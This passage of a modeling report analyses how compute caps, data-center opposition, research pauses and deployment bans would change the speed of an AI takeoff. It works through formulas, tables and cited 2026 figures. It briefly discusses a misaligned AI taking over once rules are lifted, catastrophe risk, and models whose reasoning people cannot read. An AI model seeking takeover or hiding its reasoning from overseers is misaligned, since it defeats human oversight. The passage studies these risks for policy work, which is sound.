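Their evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and extending it to 2023 means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay makes this criticism and adds that better data more easily explains why capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data has mattered far more than most recent changes to algorithms. If that is right, a cap would do less to slow progress, unless making good data requires a model larger than the cap allows.

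More recent work suggests that scale-dependent gains continued after the transformer. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that enlarging a model during training saves a greater share of compute at larger budgets. It also recommends that researchers routinely distinguish such methods from those that save the same share at every size.

Public data is poorly suited to that separation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that it requires comparing gains at fixed compute across budgets of very different sizes, and leaves this to future work. Some developers already collect the right data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers tested every change to their pretraining recipe on a "ladder" of increasingly large models and measured the compute it saved at each size. If several labs published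 such results, modelers could estimate how much a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would reduce the value of today's algorithms. They would still need the experiment with research budgets to learn how fast new algorithms would arrive.

### How a fixed cap erodes

A fixed cap limits computation, but the capability that developers can get from that computation keeps rising. Let the compute needed for a given capability fall by a factor of a each year. A model that takes R FLOP to train today will then fit under a cap of K FLOP after

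ln(R/K) / ln(a) years.

Estimates of *a* vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard figure of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. For 2023 to 2025, it finds a median of 16-fold across capability levels, or about 60-fold with a weighted average. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 50-fold. The table shows what these rates would mean for a model that currently needs 100 times more compute than the cap allows.

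| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the model fits under a fixed cap | Reduction in the cap needed over two years to keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 100-fold |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 256-fold |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3,600-fold |

The highest rates probably overstate erosion under a worldwide cap. They describe catching up with capabilities that other models already have, which developers often do by distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. The usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could legally train new, larger models to distill from, so developers would eventually be unable to make further gains this way. Gundlach and colleagues' results also imply that a low cap erodes more slowly than a high one. They estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold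 for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 scale over roughly the same period.

Developers can also get around a cap without better pretraining. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists running models for longer, distillation, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. Some proposals try to cover these methods too. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count a teacher model's compute as part of the distilled model's and set a separate limit on how fast a model runs.

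The proposed caps vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that thousandfold difference equals a little over six years of algorithmic progress.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest of these levels in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the limit this low, below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer in case algorithms improve. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would learn from these runs how fast algorithms were still improving.

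The draft also lets officials lower the cap. The head of its technical body can do so immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto, so one government could restore the old cap by refusing to agree. Keep the Future Human proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP that an international agency could lower to compensate for better algorithms, or raise if it judged that safe.

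A modeler should represent a fixed cap and a falling one differently. A fixed cap only slows progress. If regulators instead lower the cap exactly as fast as algorithms improve, the effective compute of the largest run stays constant and training adds no new capability. To choose the right reduction, regulators would have to measure algorithmic progress, and the table shows that current estimates differ by a factor of 400 after two years. A steady schedule would also fail to offset sudden algorithmic jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

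A cap also has a practical lower limit. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a cluster needs about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after a little over four years the cluster could train in a week a model that would take two years with today's algorithms. Regulators would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as training. Barnett's 2026 paper argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research.

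## Slower investment and public opposition to data centers

When a town refuses a data center, the developer may build in the next county, pay more for another site or give up, and the lab that wanted the computers gets them late or not at all. The refusal does not limit the size of training runs, and takeoff models do not include land, permits or local opposition, so an analyst has to represent it as either lower investment or less compute per dollar.

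### Slower growth in spending

Investment growth is an input to Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, so a slowdown can be modeled by changing that input. After wake-up, world spending on chips grows by about 22 percent a year, compounded continuously, and triples in five years. If public hostility halves that rate to 11 percent, spending rises by only 73 percent over the same period.

Halving the growth of total spending makes almost no difference to the largest training run at first. Because that run's share of the world's chips also triples each year, its budget grows at a continuous rate of ln(3) + 0.22, or about 1.32. The change lowers this rate to 1.21, a reduction of 8 percent. Once the share reaches its ceiling, the run's budget can grow only as fast as total spending, so the same change halves its growth. Looking only at the first years of the boom would therefore understate the effect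 of backlash.

Hostility also has no effect on the date of wake-up in the model, which comes when AI can "readily" automate 6 percent of tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts a task as readily automatable if the necessary changes to engineering and workflow would be profitable and take an organization less than a year. If unions and regulators kept AI out of offices, investors in the model would still wake up on the same date, although real investors would see much smaller revenues. An analyst who expects such resistance to delay the boom has to raise the 6 percent threshold manually.

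### A higher price for building quickly

GATE offers a more natural place for opposition that raises costs, in its formula for the extra cost of expanding compute quickly:

I_Q = Q / (χ · a · H) × [(1 + a · I_q · H / Q)^χ − 1]

I_Q is the money spent, and I_q is what the same hardware would have cost without hurry. Q is the stock of compute and H is the computation per year that a dollar of hardware provides, so I_q · H / Q is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the stock. The parameter a sets how soon haste becomes expensive, and χ sets how steeply the cost then rises. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory starts production about two years after construction begins.

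An analyst can represent local opposition by raising the value of a. The table uses χ = 3 and two values of a, all chosen only for illustration.

| Compute added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost per dollar of hardware, a = 1 | Cost per dollar of hardware, a = 1.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.10 | $1.16 | 5% |
| 50% | $1.58 | $1.94 | 22% |
| 100% | $2.33 | $3.25 | 39% |

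Public opposition probably adds a percentage to costs that varies by row, as in the table, whereas a hardware tax would add the same percentage in every row. A developer who needs one site can look for a willing county, but an industry that needs hundreds at once will run out of willing counties. If so, opposition adds most to costs in a fast takeoff, when the whole industry is building.

However, GATE cannot represent delays in adding compute. Hardware becomes available as soon as the planner pays for it, so a moratorium that holds up a site for a year can appear only as a higher price. The model also has no variable for electricity, although several local bans apply only above a certain number of megawatts. Its only physical limit on compute is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on how much heat the whole planet can shed. An analyst could lower that limit to imitate a power shortage, but would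 have to keep raising it by hand as chips become more energy-efficient.

### Investors who expect too little

With GATE's research wedge, ξ, the planner counts each research dollar as only 1/ξ of a dollar. For software, the gain in growth that the planner expects from slightly more research spending is then

(1/ξ) · θ · λ · S^(−φ) · (I/ξ)^(λ−1),

with the same symbols as in GATE's law for algorithms, and the formula for chip research has the same form. The paper prints both formulas without the leading 1/ξ. With λ below one, the printed version would make a wedge above one *raise* the expected gain, which contradicts the surrounding text, so the factor has probably just dropped out.

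With λ = 0.5 and a wedge of 2, research looks 29 percent less productive than it is. If nothing else changes, the planner halves research spending, and software improves at 71 percent of its former rate.

According to a footnote in the paper, the planner solves the whole problem once, under the wrong belief, and never revises the plan, even as research turns out better than expected. This is acceptable for modeling a tax, which firms still owe however well their research goes, but it represents fear poorly, since a frightened investor who watches competitors get rich will usually come back. To let the fear fade, the analyst would have to stop the run, lower the wedge and solve again.

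The wedge is also the wrong way to model opposition to data centers, because it does not affect hardware purchases. It would be better for modeling public opposition to AI research itself, or a loss of shareholder confidence in that research.

GATE's uncertainty feature gives the planner doubts that do fade. The possible courses of automation, f₁, f₂ and so on, stay identical until one of them levels off. The planner gives each a probability, G(f_i), and chooses the investment plan x that maximizes

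Σ G(f_i) · U(x, f_i),

where U is the value of consumption if f_i is true. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will level off at 30 percent of tasks, a 30 percent chance that it will level off at 60 percent, and a 40 percent chance of full automation. When AI passes 30 percent of tasks, the planner drops the first possibility and divides the other two probabilities by 0.7. Confidence in full automation rises to 57 percent, and it reaches 100 percent when AI passes the second mark.

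Until then, investment is lower because the expected payoff is smaller and because a risk-averse planner dislikes the chance of having built data centers for an automation boom that stops halfway. But because the actual outcome in GATE is always full automation, the planner receives only good news. Investors in the model can therefore grow more confident over time but can't lose confidence, as they might if a backlash followed an accident.

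### Voters and local governments in 2026

On November 3, 2026, American voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly everywhere, and its one win came in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. An analyst can't convert these results directly into lost compute, because a ban doesn't reduce construction in a town where nobody planned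 to build.

Local governments had been acting for months before the vote. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, usually while officials wrote standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). The pauses tend to be short. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* lists a six-month pause in Prince George's County, Maryland, and a one-year pause in Groton, Connecticut.

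States have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In July, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year (Brookings, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*). Texas also paused permits, and BloombergNEF analysts estimated that this put 20 percent of the US pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, 2026).

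Several organizations track the data center projects that opponents have stopped, and their totals differ widely. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of projects that developers canceled in 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the third quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that Relae counted 16 canceled projects worth $64 billion in the same quarter, up from seven projects a year earlier. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives a first-quarter total of 75 projects worth about $130 billion, but this includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones. Its total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low because only about 60 percent of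 projects disclose their planned spending.

### From canceled projects to months of delay

To include these decisions in a takeoff model, a modeler needs to estimate how much compute they removed and from what date. Dollar figures are a poor starting point because it may be unclear whether they include chips. Suppose a gigawatt of data center costs $50 billion with its chips and $12 billion without them. Heatmap's $260 billion would then represent about 5 gigawatts if developers announce the full cost, or about 22 if they announce only the cost of the buildings and power equipment.

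Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on a project-by-project review by the research firm SemiAnalysis. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoria, but only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to be delayed. Most moratoria did not cover the project's site, did not affect its permits or did not overlap with its timeline. The industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027, so the delays would affect at most about 6 percent of that year's additions, and less if some of the delayed capacity was due later.

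SemiAnalysis's figure leaves out the Texas pause and covers only places with a moratorium, but opponents often win without one. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments formally denied seven, developers withdrew five, and zoning bans stopped the other four. Heatmap's total, however, includes early-stage proposals, some of which would have failed anyway. The two results are therefore compatible, because opponents can block many plans with little effect on the data centers that open next year.

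Let B be the capacity that opponents stop in a year, P the capacity the industry planned to add, and r the share of B that developers rebuild elsewhere in time. The build-out then falls behind schedule by

12 × B × (1 − r) / P months.

| Case | B (GW) | P (GW) | Delay if none is rebuilt | Delay if half is rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria, using SemiAnalysis's audit | 2.3 | 38 | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
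| Heatmap's total at $50 billion per GW | 5.2 | 38 | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| Heatmap's total at $12 billion per GW | 21.7 | 38 | 6.8 months | 3.4 months |
| A fifth of the US additions expected in 2028 | 12.4 | 62.2 | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The two Heatmap rows are too pessimistic for 2027 because they treat every canceled project as one that would have opened that year. The last row applies BloombergNEF's 20 percent to a single year and counts those projects as lost, although BloombergNEF estimated the share of the whole pipeline that was at risk.

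The value of r is a guess. The AI Now Institute warns that developers may respond to a local ban by moving to a neighboring district with weaker rules, but it doesn't estimate what share would do so. The totals from Heatmap, Relae and Data Center Watch cover only what stopped, not what reappeared elsewhere. Researchers could measure r by following the developers of canceled projects for two years and recording what they built instead. A statewide pause should lower r because developers could no longer move to the next county, though they might still move to another state.

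Nobody seems to have measured the net delay from blocking data centers, which is hard to estimate because it depends on when the blocked projects would otherwise have opened. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, with power constraints and shortages of grid equipment among the causes. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026), from SemiAnalysis, disputes a similar claim about American capacity. If a project would have spent a year waiting for transformers anyway, a six-month moratorium during that year adds no delay. And if chips are scarcer than sites, the chips meant for a refused data center will go to another one, so the world loses no compute.

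Even the full 6 percent would have little effect on a frontier lab. In Gan's model, a lab with 6 percent fewer chips throughout the takeoff would reach TED-AI about eleven days later. The loss could be much larger for one lab if the refused site was the campus it needed for its next big training run, but an analyst working from national totals would miss this.

The outlook for 2028 is less certain. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, find that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states is under construction. They expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, most of it not yet under construction, and they call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk. Their forecast implies that annual additions will grow by about 64 percent from 2027 to 2028. US capacity and world spending on chips are different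 measures, but if a backlash halved this growth, it would still be about 32 percent, well above the 22 percent that Davidson assumed for chip spending in a world that had woken up.

Lowering compute growth from today would therefore put the loss too early. It would be better to leave 2027 almost unchanged, remove a block of capacity in 2028 and restore some of it about a year later. Some effects may also outlast the moratoria. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes a policy package that would have large developers contribute to grid upgrades and would reconsider their tax incentives. Models should include those changes in the price of hardware, so that they continue to slow investment after permits resume.

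## Pauses and what builds up during them

A lab that stops capability research for a year may still install new chips, collect data from its customers, work on better algorithms and study the safety of its existing models. An order to "pause for 12 months" doesn't specify which of these must also stop. Whatever builds up unused during the pause is an overhang, and it can speed up progress once the pause ends.

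### The arithmetic of a twelve-month halt

Gan's law of progress, which gave the delays from slower chip growth, also works for pauses. The lab still needs 31.65 months' worth of research at its starting capacity, which doubles every 12 months. Suppose it does no capability research for the first 12 months but keeps installing chips. It then restarts with twice its original capacity, and the time T that it still needs satisfies

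2 × (2^(T/12) − 1) / 0.05776 = 31.65.

This gives T ≈ 11.2 months. TED-AI arrives in month 23.2 instead of month 18, so a 12-month pause delays it by only 5.2 months, the same figure Gan reports. The pause delays earlier milestones more, by 6 months for the halfway point of capability and by the full 12 months for the first small step beyond the Automated Coder.

Now move the pause to the halfway point, which the lab reaches after about 15.1 months. It has done 76 percent of the research by then, and 7.6 months' worth remains. When it restarts in month 27.1, its capacity is 4.8 times what it had at the beginning. The second half of the takeoff therefore takes 1.5 months instead of 2.9, and TED-AI is 10.6 months late. A late pause delays the end more because there is less research left for the extra chips to speed up. The price is that the lab passes through the most dangerous levels of capability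 in about half the time. (Slower chip growth has the opposite pattern, since it leaves the lab free to use the chips it already has.)

If the chip stock also stops growing, the lab restarts where it left off and the delay is 12 months in either case.

A pause might instead prohibit only the training of stronger models and let researchers keep looking for better algorithms. Gan's law does not separate training from algorithm research, but it can give an extreme case, in which researchers keep making discoveries at the pace their old models allow and the lab can apply all of them on the day the pause ends. If the pause begins at the start, capability jumps from 0 to 0.21 that day and TED-AI comes 1.2 months late. If it begins at the halfway point, capability jumps straight to TED-AI, because researchers need less than five months to make the discoveries for the whole second half.

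| What stops for 12 months | Delay to TED-AI, pause from the start | Delay to TED-AI, pause from halfway | Time from halfway to TED-AI once the later pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 5.2 months | 10.6 months | 1.5 months |
| Capability research and chip growth | 12 months | 12 months | 2.9 months |
| Only the training of stronger models | 1.2 months | 9.1 months | None |
| Capability research, with a smaller research share afterwards | 12 months | 12 months | 2.9 months |

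The third row is too pessimistic about pauses, since the value of some ideas only becomes clear in a large training run. But some progress would still carry over, as would the customer data and practice tasks that a lab prepares for its next model. Gan's law has no term for data, so an analyst would have to count the data and tasks as research.

The last row comes from what Gan calls the replay identity. Compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that restarts after 12 months can follow its original path exactly, a year late, by using 12.5 percent of its compute for research instead of 50 percent. It can use the remaining chips to serve customers or do safety research. On this view, a stock of new chips does not have to produce a burst of progress, provided someone limits their use after the pause as well as during it. This would be hard for a regulator to enforce, because the limit has to hold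 through the whole takeoff, when labs have the most to gain from breaking it.

Longer pauses make the restart more abrupt. After a three-year pause, research capacity is eight times as large. In Gan's example, a leading lab that pauses for that long from the start reaches TED-AI in month 39.6, so it makes 18 months of progress in the 3.6 months after the pause ends.

### When a pause makes the takeoff faster

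Even these compressed takeoffs end later than they would have without a pause. But in a toy model from the debate over AI pauses, a pause can raise the peak speed of progress during the explosive part of the takeoff.

The model measures capability by adding up orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. The explosive phase starts when the total reaches 36, whatever the mix. Each of the three has a fixed pool of possible gains, and the unused part of the pool is its overhang. Before the explosive phase, people use up each pool at the same slow percentage rate. Afterwards AI does the work and the rates are about a hundred times higher, with software fastest because new code doesn't require building a factory.

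Since the starting total is fixed, a smaller overhang in one pool means a larger one in another. If a pause on software research leaves software one order of magnitude behind, money or better chips have to make up the difference before the explosion can start, and an extra order of magnitude of software gains is still available when it does. If bigger training budgets made up the difference, there are also more AI researchers to find those gains, since a lab can run more copies of a new model on the larger cluster that trained it. The takeoff model assumes that the number of copies rises with the square root of investment and research output with the square root of the number of copies, so ten times the investment gives about 1.8 times the research.

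The published runs approximate a pause by using up the investment pool three times as fast before the explosion, which the model's author argues has a similar effect to pausing software. Peak speed rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the effect of extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with it. The absolute numbers are meaningless, as the author more or less admits, but the rough doubling shows that the speedup depends heavily on the extra copies. Raising investment growth in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also made takeoff faster, which weakly supports this result.

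In this model, a pause backfires when it stops mainly software while spending and chips continue, and when the explosion would otherwise have begun before investment reached its maximum. A pause that stops all three equally only delays the start of the explosion. If the explosion is far enough off that investment will reach its maximum first anyway, early spending doesn't change the peak.

Treating the pools as fixed is a weakness of the model, because world spending on chips keeps growing. The pool of possible investment is therefore larger after a pause than before it, even if the labs spent nothing in the meantime. The model also gives only the maximum speed that technology permits. A government that could enforce the pause might be able to hold progress below that speed afterwards, as in the last row of the table above.

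### The dry-tinder objection to Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a deal between the United States and China, comes close to the dangerous combination in the toy model. From about 2030, the deal holds back software while the world keeps building chips. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Davidson warns that if the deal collapses, somebody can use all those chips for an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve the software that runs them.

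The essay takes its numbers from the scenario's supplements. Compute grows about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. The speed-up is therefore 5² = 25 in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

That calculation is very sensitive to the factor of five. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work published the day after the scenario, gives a best guess that a tenth of the compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Gan's exponent of one half implies a factor of 3.2, just below that interval.

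| Speed-up from ten times the compute | A one-year explosion, after 100 times more compute | A one-year explosion, after 10,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 37 days | 3.7 days |
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

All of the rows extend a guess about one order of magnitude over four, and the results for 2040 are hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps of research take time however many chips there are. For example, more chips can't speed up an experiment that has to run for a week. If 5 percent of the original year is waiting that chips can't shorten, the 2040 explosion takes nearly 19 days instead of 14 hours, which is still very fast but gives governments time to act.

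Algorithms can build up during a pause as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that breaks the deal could apply all the banned methods almost at once, much like the lab in the third row of the pause table. More companies and countries also acquire enough chips for an intelligence explosion as the decade goes on, so the number of possible violators rises along with the speed of a possible explosion.

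How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. In one case from Forethought's essay, an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, so making the explosion a hundred times faster hardly changes anything. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, then the deal has created what it was meant to prevent. The scenario puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50 percent, so a modeler can't treat its collapse as a remote possibility.

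The scenario already included a plan for dealing with accumulated chips, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. American data centers go to Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips run only while China sends encrypted permission. Chinese data centers go to Canada on the same terms. If either country cheats, the other destroys the cheater's compute. This threat is meant to prevent a fast intelligence explosion, however many chips have built up.

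Davidson doubts that threatening to attack a violator's data centers would work. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, and more days could pass before the attack. By his figures, the intelligence explosion might be over by then, though it would not be if it involved a few weeks of unavoidable waiting. A violator could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing the data centers.

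His main worry is that the other country would choose not to attack. As in nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation would discourage China from destroying American data centers, since it would lose its own in return. The exchange also wouldn't improve China's position in a race. In the scenario's 2040, China has more than half as much compute as the United States, but its cold-storage reserve, which would survive the exchange, is only about a tenth the size of the American one. The attack would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, or it could soon rebuild, and by then that would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

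Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but both governments would have to trust an AI with that decision while they are still working out how to make AI trustworthy.

His preferred alternative is to freeze chip production and let capability rise slowly through software. In the toy model, this uses up the software overhang first and leaves less of it to drive an explosion. The freeze also keeps more options open, because a country can build more data centers later but will be very reluctant to demolish the ones it has.

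The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A could limit compute instead of algorithms, and says this version would be easier to enforce. But it told a reader that it deliberately chose to expand compute because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. Progress that relies on huge numbers of chips therefore helps only the projects that inspectors can see. Davidson concedes this, and also that capability from more chips is probably safer than capability from new designs. A very large model can reason in readable text, while a more efficient one may reason in internal signals that people can't read. He supports Plan A overall and is unsure which version is safer.

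The disagreement is therefore about whether the deal is more likely to fail through a public collapse or through a secret project that nobody finds. A takeoff model can estimate how fast events would move after either failure, but the probability of each has to come from another source.

### What a pause can gain

So far a pause has only cost time or stored up trouble. To show a benefit, a model needs something useful that grows while capability stands still. In Gan's model this is safety knowledge, S, which reduces the monthly danger of catastrophe:

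danger = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the danger of having models of capability F in the world for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger model. During a pause, the second term is zero, but the danger from existing models remains. S keeps rising, and it protects against every later model.

Gan's figure of 8.3 percent less danger for each month of ordinary safety research corresponds to a monthly rise in S of 0.086. Over a year, S rises by 1.03, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. With a year-long pause at the start and chips frozen, total danger over the takeoff falls from 1.386 to 0.493, plus 0.018 from the year of waiting. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total danger), so it falls from 75 percent to 40 percent. Gan fitted the 8.3 percent rate to that drop, so reproducing it is not evidence that pauses work.

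Comparisons between pauses are more informative, although they rest on the same rate. During a pause, the lab learns 2.16 times as fast as usual if it moves its idle research compute to safety, and half as fast if it gives all its compute to customers. If each pause lasts 12 months and starts at its own best date, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent when the idle compute goes to safety and about 63 percent when all compute goes to customers. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, pausing and moving the idle compute to safety lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 55.

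None of this appears in the capability curve. If the two pauses start on the same date, their curves are identical, because the law of progress has no variable for safety knowledge. GATE doesn't have one either, so a pause in that model can only be a loss.

Pausing early is usually best in Gan's model, because the first AI models pose little danger during the pause and all the later danger is still ahead. At the usual level of safety research, an extra month of pause does more harm than good after month 15.9. Starting later can be better if stronger AI models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones. The best time to start is then month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

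Gan treats overhang in almost the opposite way to Davidson. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start, with chips still accumulating, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Waiting adds 0.028 to total danger, but the extra chips then let the lab move through the later levels faster, which removes 0.201 because people are exposed to each dangerous model for less time. Only pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the risk.

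This result depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that it could fail if haste itself is dangerous, which is the premise of Davidson's objection. If the danger of each step rose in proportion to speed, a 12-month pause at the halfway point would nearly double the danger of the steps that follow. An analyst who wants to know whether an overhang is harmful should test this assumption first.

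The gain also depends on what happens in other countries. In Gan's two-country version, a joint 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent, compared with 80 percent when both countries race. That assumes all danger ends when the first country reaches TED-AI. If the second country's takeoff must also finish, the same pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. It is also unclear whether such a pause could last 24 months, especially since a rival can catch up faster as chips accumulate.

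Institutions are harder to include. Governments could use a pause to train inspectors, pass laws and build trust in each other's monitoring, but none of these models has a variable for that. The closest is Gan's assumption that half of ordinary safety learning takes time but no dedicated compute. An analyst could add a similar stock for institutions, which would make pauses look more valuable in a fast takeoff, where capability grows faster than anything that depends on calendar time. But nobody has data on how quickly such a stock would grow or how much danger it would remove.

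Some proposed pauses end when a condition is met instead of on a date. In Plan A, the consortium stops scaling until it is confident it can prevent model theft. The AI Futures Project describes Plan S, an indefinite halt that might end with progress on alignment or reliable lie detectors. Adding a variable S for safety knowledge makes the length of such a pause an output of the model. Cutting later danger tenfold requires S to rise by ln(10), or about 2.3. That takes 27 months at the usual level of safety research, or 12 months if the idle research compute goes to safety. Both times double if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes.

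## Restricting deployment versus restricting internal research

A pause stops research but lets customers keep the AI they have. A deployment ban keeps AI out of offices, hospitals and shops while labs continue to improve it. Anger about lost jobs seems more likely to produce a deployment ban, since a ban protects the jobs directly. The effect of a ban on takeoff is harder to model than that of a pause, and whether a ban speeds up or slows down takeoff depends on where the lab's chips come from.

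### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. He measures capability takeoff mainly by the time from 20 percent automation to 100 percent, and impact takeoff by the time from 5 percent annual growth in world output to 20 percent. A ban on commercial use delays 20 percent growth, but it may not change what AI could do if the law allowed it.

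AI's capabilities can take off faster than its impact, or the reverse. If AI improves quickly but governments lift their restrictions over several decades, its impact grows slowly. If adoption delays shrink as AI improves, its impact catches up quickly, as in Davidson's extreme case, where rules keep AI out of the economy until a misaligned AI takes over.

An analyst who judged those rules by growth figures could consider them a success even after dangerous capabilities had emerged. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after such capabilities, so he puts most weight on measures of capability. Low growth also isn't good evidence that a ban is working, because in his growth model a shortage of physical capital can hold output back however much cognitive labor AI supplies.

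He also cares about takeoff speed because it affects how much warning people get. A deployment ban might reduce that warning. Commercial AI would harm fewer people, but fewer would see what it can do, and legislators would have less reason to look inside the labs.

### What a deployment ban does to research

In a model where AI's earnings pay for chips, a deployment ban slows research. If nobody may use the digital workers in *GATE*, output doesn't rise and there is less to invest. A planner with perfect foresight would react even earlier, because it buys chips only to raise future consumption. A permanent ban on all use would make new AI chips worthless to it as soon as it learned of the ban. If the ban had a known end date, the planner would probably postpone most purchases until shortly before then. GATE's policy levers don't include a ban on use, so an analyst would have to add one.

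Davidson's Full Takeoff Model allows more selective restrictions because it treats the general economy, chip research and algorithm research separately. An analyst could block automation in the general economy and allow it in the other two. But investment growth is an input, so labs in the model would keep increasing their spending even with no customers. An analyst who thinks investors would leave would also have to lower that growth.

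The AI Futures Model and Gan's model take the growth of a lab's compute as given, so a deployment ban can speed up research, because chips that served customers become available for experiments. The lab in Gan's model gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. If a ban moves the customers' share to capability research, that research has 1.9 times as much compute and runs about 1.38 (√1.9) times as fast.

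The table combines this gain with several guesses about how lost revenue affects the lab's compute. It uses Gan's law of progress for his main scenario and his slower, 36-month takeoff.

| What happens to the lab's compute | Months to TED-AI, 18-month takeoff | Months to TED-AI, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Ban, growth continues as before | 14.6 | 31.2 |
| Ban, growth rate halved from the start | 17.6 | 43.8 |
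| Ban, growth stops after 12 months | 14.8 | 47.3 |
| Ban, growth stops at once | 23.0 | 87.9 |

In the fast takeoff, the ban makes TED-AI arrive sooner unless the lab runs out of money almost immediately. Even if the lab never buys another chip after the first year, it reaches TED-AI about three months sooner. In the slow takeoff, the same loss of funding delays TED-AI by 11 months. A deployment ban is therefore a poor way to slow a takeoff that is already under way and expected to be short, although it might work well if imposed years earlier.

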